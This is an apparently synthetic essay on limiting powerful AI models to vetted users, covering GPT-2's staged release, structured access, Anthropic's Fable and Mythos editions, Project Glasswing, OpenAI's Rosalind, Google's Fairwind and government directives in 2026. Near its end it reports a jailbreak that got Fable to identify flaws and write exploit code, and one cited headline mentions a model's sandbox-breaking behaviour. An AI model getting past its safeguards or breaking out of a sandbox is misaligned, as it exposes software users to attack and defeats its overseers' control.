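# Restricting powerful AI models to vetted researchers: feasibility, criteria for trust and the problems of gatekeeping

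## What restricting a model to vetted researchers involves

Restricting an AI model to vetted researchers means giving the model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to people and organizations that someone has checked beforehand. Vetting covers who the applicants are, where they work, what they want the model for and how well they would protect it. A standing scheme for admitting such users is called a trusted access program. The gatekeeper, which decides whom to admit, has usually been the company that built the model, though a government, a research institution or an independent body could do the job. "Researchers" here can include people who test computer systems for weaknesses, maintainers of free software and drug developers, as well as academics.

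Developers restrict a model to vetted researchers when they judge it too dangerous for general release but useful enough that some people should have access. OpenAI tried an early version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. In 2026 the practice became routine at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and for a time the US government itself approved customers.

### Dual-use abilities

An ability is dual-use when it can be used both to protect and to harm. The standard example is finding flaws in software. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider take over the computer running the program. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, spent 2026 hunting for such flaws with successive versions of Anthropic's Claude models. A Mozilla engineer said that the November version roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos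 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An attacker could give the model the same code and instruction and get the same list of flaws. The attacker would then write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in, and try to use it before Firefox users had installed the fix.

In biology, the overlap between beneficial and dangerous work is older than AI. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the germ they want to prevent. AI models now have abilities that can be used in both ways. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this virus to carry genes into cells. Anthropic's strongest models beat programs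 built specially for proteins, although the company had not trained them for the task. That skill could speed up gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, and Anthropic warns that capable adversaries exploit this by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A filter that checks only the request will therefore sometimes block a vaccine maker or help an impostor. Vetting is an attempt to supply the missing information about who is asking.

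### The whole model, the safeguards and the weights

Restricting access can mean restricting the whole model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a program named Project Glasswing, and nobody else could use it in any form.

A developer can instead release the model to everyone but lift some of its safeguards only for vetted users. These safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse, block or reroute risky requests. Anthropic was already doing this on a small scale in May 2025, exempting some users from its output filters after manually checking whether their organization was legitimate, whether it complied with company policy and how it protected information. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offers selected institutions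 "a less restricted version of our services".

The gatekeeper can instead restrict the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Vetted customers of Anthropic and OpenAI send requests to the restricted models over the internet and receive answers, but they do not get the weights.

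### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

The first well-known attempt to hold back a language model came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but declined to publish the full model's weights, training data or training code. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company released a much smaller version, 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

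OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up information such as passwords). It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that holding the weights back would keep the number of organizations able to do so small at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. Within a day of the announcement, the teaching and research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), making a case for release without claiming to settle the question.

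OpenAI then released GPT-2 in steps over nine months. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. From May it also shared the larger versions privately with partners, so GPT-2 is an early case of vetted access as well as delayed release. By August four research organizations were studying the unreleased model. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the model's output.

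Their results gave reasons both for and against release. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported that people in the Cornell survey gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version public since August. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. But the Middlebury researchers had shown that they could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) also lists the benefits OpenAI had observed, and what it had learned from partners, among its reasons for publishing.

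OpenAI concluded that staged release combined with sharing among partners would probably be a foundation of responsible publication, and it offered GPT-2 as a test case for the developers of later, more powerful models. The result is hard to interpret, because the absence of visible misuse could mean either that the delay gave people time to prepare or that the model could not have done much harm. The delay also depended on other groups' restraint. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model.

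GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. About half of its samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit, and it did worse on technical subjects. The model that Anthropic presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. GPT-2 is therefore a useful precedent for how to restrict access to a model, but it provides little evidence about the danger of today's models.

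### Structured access

Developers now use a method called structured access, which lets people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself. The term comes from *Structured Access*, a chapter by Shevlane (2022), a researcher at the University of Oxford. Shevlane denied that GPT-2 was an example, because OpenAI had controlled the risk by publishing smaller models first, which he called selective disclosure. Smaller models are worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

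He starts by observing that a model is both information, in the form of files that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that can write text or find flaws in code. A developer can therefore give people limited use of the tool while keeping the files. Disclosing only part of the information works poorly for dual-use technology, because no amount of it enables only the good uses. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. This made the chatbot unusable for most people until they found a substitute for the code online, which gave them full use of it.

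Shevlane divides the controls on a hosted model into two groups. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer can train them into the model or apply them through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from removing the use controls or building a copy that lacks them. Use controls do little without this second group, since a person who holds the weights can train back whatever the developer trained out.

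The developer's control therefore depends on where the model runs. If it runs on servers the developer controls, users have to log in and all their requests pass through the developer's systems. The developer can record and cap requests, change the rules and close accounts. Once the model's weights are on someone else's computer, the developer cannot see how they are used, take them back or stop the recipient from passing them on. Even a gradual release can fail to go as planned. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022 and meant to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later. A hosted model can also be withdrawn from all its users at once, which no government could do with weights already copied to thousands of hard drives. On June 12, 2026, three days after launching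 two new models, Anthropic suspended access to both under a US government directive, and it later restored them.

Even when a developer hosts the model, users can train a model of their own on the answers they receive, a practice known as distillation. Shevlane listed it as a threat in 2022, and Anthropic now describes it as industrial in scale. Hosting also doesn't settle who should decide who gets access. Shevlane took seriously the objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets which capability, but he did not choose between them.

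### One model in two editions: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic, for example, launched a single underlying model under two names on June 9, 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anyone can buy Claude Fable, but only vetted users can get Claude Mythos, which has some safeguards lifted.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check for risky requests to Fable and harmful answers. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers instead of Fable, and the user sees a notice. In the November 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology.

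At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the filters were very broad, because Anthropic preferred to release the model early and narrow them later. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting the weaker model. By August Anthropic had rewritten the rules behind the biology classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, though virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits. In September the public edition was allowed to look for software flaws but not to write exploits for them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable 5.2 followed in November, with about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor in early testing. It still hands off exploit writing, most biology research and penetration testing (attacking a system with its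 owner's permission to find weak points).

The two editions hardly differ outside those subjects, and they cost the same. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene.

What a vetted user may do with Mythos depends on the program that admitted them. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

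| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software, confirming and ranking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits and other attack tools | Organizations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations only | Up to 25 |

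No tier allows extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps records of use for 30 days by default, although some customers are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees policy violations. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program lifts the limits on professional biology but leaves every other safeguard in place, so a vaccine researcher admitted to the program is not also allowed to use the model to write exploits.

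Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security without this kind of vetting. Claude Security scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Because the product limits users to this task, it matters less who they are.

Vetted access differs from free credits for academics, which lower the price of using a model but don't change its safeguards. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic offered up to $50,000 in credits per project but kept biologists and chemists on its Opus models. Outside safety testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, may also get a model without safeguards, but they use it to measure the most it can do, while vetted researchers use it for their work.

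### The three positions

Few people in this debate want every model open to everyone without conditions. They disagree mostly about who should control access and for how long. One camp would let developers choose who gets access, so that defenders get a head start, using a capability before attackers have it. Another wants governments to choose, because it thinks decisions about public danger should not rest with the company selling the product. A third would keep access broad and put the effort into stronger defenses. The camps also disagree about whether anyone can define trust well enough to check for it, and how often vetting admits the wrong people or turns away the right ones. They dispute whether a restriction can withstand theft, deception and insiders (approved users who misuse their access), and how long it lasts before others build or release something equivalent. Other questions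 are how much restrictions set back scientists without access and who should oversee the gatekeeper.

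## The case for a temporary head start chosen by the developer

When it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, Anthropic made the fullest case for letting developers choose who gets early access, and OpenAI and Google have since used parts of the same argument. The argument is that locking away a model that could do serious harm would achieve little in the long run, because other companies will soon have similar models, but that until they do, defenders can use it to repair what attackers would target. It also assumes that the company can identify those defenders and get the model to them sooner than anyone else could. The argument depends on all of these premises, and each is open to a different doubt.

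### The premises

Anthropic's evidence of danger came from software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It found another in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Few people have the skill to find such mistakes, and that scarcity used to protect everyone. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quoted Anthropic's figures on exploits. The company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several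 hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic reran the experiment. The claim of danger depends on whether outsiders can confirm an increase that large.

Anthropic also forecast in its June update, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) likewise describes advanced biological capabilities as increasingly available to scientists. If these capabilities do spread, a restriction can only delay wider access, and its value depends on how long rivals take to catch up.

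Defenders can use a head start because a repaired flaw stays repaired. If Microsoft fixes a mistake in Windows before attackers learn of it, everyone who installs the update is protected, and a model that attackers get a year later won't find that flaw in the updated software. Flynn (2026), a Google vice president for security, called this period a "vital adaptation window" in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The reasoning fails if defenders find flaws much faster than they can fix them, or if some of the people who would have done the most good with the model don't get access.

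Choosing the defenders looked easy at first, because only a few companies make the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that everyone else depends on. For its June expansion, Anthropic looked for organizations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But important organizations aren't necessarily trustworthy, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. At that scale, a developer needs criteria for trust that it can check, a low rate of mistakes, and some way to stop approved users from misusing their access or letting it leak.

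The developer's main advantage over a government is speed. It learns what the model can do before anyone else, and it needs no new law to open or close an account. Anthropic argued that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. The US government was slower to settle on an approach. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order on reviewing the most powerful models before release, hours before he was due to sign it. A little over a week later, OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access in biology (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). But speed doesn't give a company the right to decide for everyone, as supporters of government control point out. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run projects like Glasswing in the medium term.

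### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Glasswing on April 7, 2026 with 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, which brought the first group to roughly 50. They could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and the open-source code they relied on.

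Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It gave another $4 million to open-source security, of which $2.5 million went to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. After the preview period, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built such safeguards yet. A week later it launched Fable with broad filters.

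Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on May 22, 2026, gave the first results. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and thought the model had a lower rate of false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic sensibly withheld the details of most flaws, since publishing them before they were repaired would have helped attackers, but this meant outsiders couldn't check the total.

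Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these serious ones. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating.

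Repairs lagged far behind discoveries. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. It noted that the usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw had only begun, and that its count was probably missing some patches. But it acknowledged that the maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Businesses fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. The head start was therefore most useful to organizations with staff to review and install repairs, and some of the gains didn't require the restricted model.

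On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements to get access. They included organizations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had barely covered. Many maintain code that governments and other organizations rely on. Anthropic also said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. On October 6 it announced that members of the emergency project would move into Specialized Access, the most permissive tier of its standing Cyber Verification Program.

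### What outside evidence supports

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on simulated attacks in which a model has to break into a network through a long series of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement, at a time when models' cyber capabilities were already improving quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of the institute's simulations. It completed one in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model had failed all ten.

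The research group Epoch AI then gathered the public evidence it could find. Its paper *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on June 11, 2026, separated finding flaws from writing exploits for them, two abilities that Anthropic had described together.

There was strong evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks (standard tests), most of which measure exploit writing, into one index and compared the result with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and both models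 were already close to the highest possible score on several older tests.

OpenAI also had a version for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. On May 14, five weeks after Glasswing began, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests suggesting that this model was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. If those tests are right, the lead over other developers was much shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic forecast in June.

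The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded for 21 notable organizations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The model may have caused much of this increase, but Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data transfer tool whose maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code.

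Epoch AI concluded that the model was probably better at finding flaws mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, described a similar benefit in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), and added that the model could scan large amounts of code much faster. These improvements save security teams real work, but they are smaller than Anthropic advertised. The evidence supports restricting exploit writing more than it supports restricting the search for flaws, and Anthropic's restrictions on Fable in September roughly followed that distinction.

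### The marketing objection

A developer that says its model is too dangerous for the public also tells customers that the model is very powerful, and the restriction stops most of them from checking. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Marcus quoted a skeptic who thought that the announcement "smells overhyped". The skeptic accepted some of the results but complained that the test conditions and the role of humans in them were unclear. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers group 80,000 Hours who had made an alarming video about the model, put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50. Restriction may also have increased demand. Axios described major companies and governments around the world clamoring for access to Mythos and its OpenAI counterpart.

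Willison agreed that such claims are a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was warranted this time. He had evidence from outside Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had noticed that AI-generated security reports had recently changed from junk into real findings. Daniel Stenberg of curl was spending hours a day on such reports. Willison also looked up the OpenBSD fix in the system's public code and found that it was three weeks old, among lines up to 27 years old.

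The reports to Linux and curl came in before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they are better evidence that AI hacking in general had become serious than that this model was special. AISI and Epoch AI provide a stronger reply, because their measurements of exploit writing don't depend on Anthropic's motives. Anthropic's warning could also be true even if the company profited from it. Still, the public first heard how dangerous the model was from the company selling it, and only people the company had admitted could test the claim directly. The objection is a good reason to want outside testing but weak evidence that Anthropic invented the danger.

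### GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI extended vetted access to biology on April 16, nine days after Glasswing began. Its model GPT-Rosalind helps with drug discovery, genetics and protein design. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific among OpenAI's customers. OpenAI was also working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on protein and catalyst design.

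Of the three companies, OpenAI came closest to proposing that a new model go first to reputable scientists. It wanted to reach those "best positioned to advance human health" while guarding against biological misuse. At first it accepted only US business customers that passed a review of their purpose, oversight and security. Everyone else could use a free add-on that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific tools and databases.

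The approved customers got a capable model. Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies, tested it on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model's best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at writing new sequences. These results are evidence that the model is useful, but they don't measure how much it would help someone make a weapon.

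On May 29 OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind for work such as outbreak modeling, early detection and screening. At the same time, it opened the model to selected agencies of the US government and its allies. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names three institutions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with supercomputing and laboratory tests to design medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments and for studying biological threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) wanted to speed up vaccine development, including for an outbreak of an Ebola strain that had no licensed vaccine.

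OpenAI calls this "defensive acceleration" and, like Anthropic, reasons that defenders should get more out of the technology than attackers do. But a head start is harder to use in biology. A software company can often ship a repair within weeks, whereas OpenAI says it usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from finding a drug target to US approval. Warning systems and outbreak plans can be ready much sooner, which may be why the program emphasizes them so heavily. It is also unclear whether the restriction is temporary. In September OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available worldwide, but still only to eligible organizations, so the arrangement now looks more like a license than a head start.

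### Google's Fairwind Program and Gemini 4 Argon

Google started with a smaller, specialized model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. On July 21 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that only governments and trusted partners would get it, to give defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws. On September 2 the company turned this into the Fairwind Program, with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners. It gave priority to governments and their cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and makers of software that millions use. The terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* forbid partners to share or resell their access. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so the people who handle applications also sell Google's services.

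Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on September 30, was a different case because it was the company's new flagship. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense. At first, only Google's own teams and vetted security partners, through Fairwind, could use it, though the US government also got early access under a voluntary arrangement. Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google wanted to keep the model from hackers and collect feedback from testers before a wider release. It reported that early testers had already used it to find a flaw in hospital software that other advanced models had missed and that exposed sensitive personal information.

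In a CNBC interview quoted in Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, gave two reasons for starting small. She said it gave Google more confidence in the model and put a tool that was strong in cyber defense into defenders' hands as soon as possible. The first is an ordinary reason for testing any product and would apply even if there were no attackers.

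Google released Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on October 13, ending an exclusive period of 13 days. Open-source maintainers needed slightly longer than that, on average, to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. The remaining difference was in safeguards. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that Fairwind partners get a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails, and that Google was opening the program to hundreds more partners. Like Anthropic, Google had moved from restricting a whole model to restricting its most dangerous uses.

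### The theory of differential access

These programs follow the theory of differential access, which researchers set out in 2025. It means shaping who gets an AI ability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as a program of this kind.

The theory begins with a complaint about developers, who tend to ask how people could misuse a model without also asking which defenders could safely adopt it. Keeping an ability from everyone doesn't keep it from determined attackers, who can steal a model, build one or use an open one that is slightly behind. Defenders would then face attacks that they had no chance to prepare for. The theory's answer depends on how dangerous the model is, and it describes three approaches:

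- **Promote Access** suits models that add little risk, including those no better than what anyone can already download. The developer opens the model widely and may pay or train important defenders to use it.
- **Manage Access** suits medium and higher risks. The developer checks users' identities and gives more trusted users more of the model's abilities. A major software maker might get nearly everything, and a smaller security firm enough to demonstrate that a flaw is real but not to plan an attack.
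- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a criminal group attack like a state. Only a handful of defenders get access, under constant monitoring. In the extreme case nobody has it except the developer and governments.

To choose between them, a developer rates the model's skills on a scale from 0, no ability, to 6, the level of a well-funded state. The highest rating in any area counts, so a model that scores 2 at one task and 5 at another is treated as a 5. The developer then considers how well each possible user could use and protect the model, and how much damage an attack on that user would cause. In one scenario, a company builds a system that finds complex flaws and gives it to vetted security researchers and open-source developers before a broader release. This early proposal to give experts access first dates from the year before Glasswing.

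Glasswing doesn't fit neatly into one category. The theory's Manage Access category covers a small group of leading software companies working together to fix flaws. But its examples for Deny by Default include a system that finds and exploits flaws too quickly for the normal reporting process to work, and by May some maintainers were asking Anthropic to slow down.

Selecting users who can protect a model favors rich organizations, a drawback also acknowledged in the theory. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets and often can't afford even basic security. The theory's suggested remedy is to choose defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. Anthropic did this in June when it admitted vendors on whom many other organizations depend. A school that installs the vendors' updates then benefits without using the model itself.

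### Three tiers of access

A newer proposal applies similar reasoning to all AI systems, not only those useful for hacking. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to cause harm. They sort systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
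| AI for Learning | Education and basic understanding of AI | Nearly anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Research, development and experiments | Users who register and identify themselves, with stricter checks for stronger systems | Open or restricted, depending on the system |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organizations, for approved purposes, with full records of use | Not available for download |

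A system's tier depends on what it can do, how independently it acts, what field it is for, and its intended use together with its safety record. As in differential access, the most worrying of these four results sets the tier, so a company can't get a powerful system into the learning tier by calling it educational. Like Shevlane, Toh and Jain want the strongest models to stay where someone can still withdraw them, but they don't claim that the tiers would prevent all misuse.

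Toh and Jain accept that only vetted users should get the strongest models, but they disagree with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about who should define the terms. Developers who assign their own tiers can act quickly, they write, but nobody independent checks the result. Laws have more authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain would instead have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the tiers, and an international standards organization keep them consistent between countries.

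## The case for letting governments decide who gets access

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to restrict their models in April 2026 and could have reversed that decision at any time. People who want governments to decide object to that freedom, even where the companies used it well. For a few weeks in June, the US government did decide, barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's models and approving the first customers for one of OpenAI's. The case for government control can now be tested against what happened.

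### Why a public authority should decide

Connor Leahy, US director of the advocacy group ControlAI, compared dangerous models to pollution in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (TIME, April 24, 2026). He said companies don't get to choose how much poison they put in his child's drinking water, because that is "the government's decision". People can argue about whether the government does the job well, he said, but the issue is "the separation of powers".

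Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman from California, told TIME that the federal government "has a role to play". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, believed that the companies were restricting their models out of genuine worry, but he still didn't know "how you get around the need for government intervention".

Leahy's comparison works well for public limits on what a company may release, but it is less helpful for choosing users. A water regulator sets one limit for every factory rather than deciding case by case who may pollute.

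The second argument is that governments have information companies lack. An intelligence agency may have learned which foreign groups are preparing attacks, or that an applicant has ties to one of them, and it can't share most of this with a company. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, makes a similar point about testing. He says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But companies can see what their users ask for. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had cut off a Chinese state-sponsored group from its models. Since each side knows things the other doesn't, this is a stronger argument for sharing information than for giving either side the final say.

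Supporters of government control also distrust the companies' incentives. A developer earns money from each customer it admits, but if one of those customers attacks a hospital, most of the harm falls on strangers. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren drew the same lesson from a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia. A voluntary restriction also binds only the company that adopts it, whereas a law would cover its competitors.

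### The executive order of June 2

The government's first step was mild. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

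In the same 60 days, agencies were to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The public might wait much longer, since the partners would get access first. The test covers hacking but not biology.

The framework was voluntary for developers, and the order expressly gives agencies no authority to create a licensing or permit requirement for new models. A May draft had allowed a review of up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump postponed that broader version, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive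 Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Giving a decision to the government therefore doesn't remove the companies' interests from it.

The order told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive AI tools, including covered models where appropriate. Developers' programs had mostly lacked this kind of help. Anthropic had been choosing organizations by how many people an attack on them could affect, and a rural hospital would never qualify on that basis.

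### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Ten days later, on June 12, with the voluntary framework still unfinished, the government used a compulsory power. It sent Anthropic a directive under export controls, the rules that limit which technology may go to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

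Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

The directive didn't bar Americans from using either model, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including American companies and laboratories.

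The government had acted on a report from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

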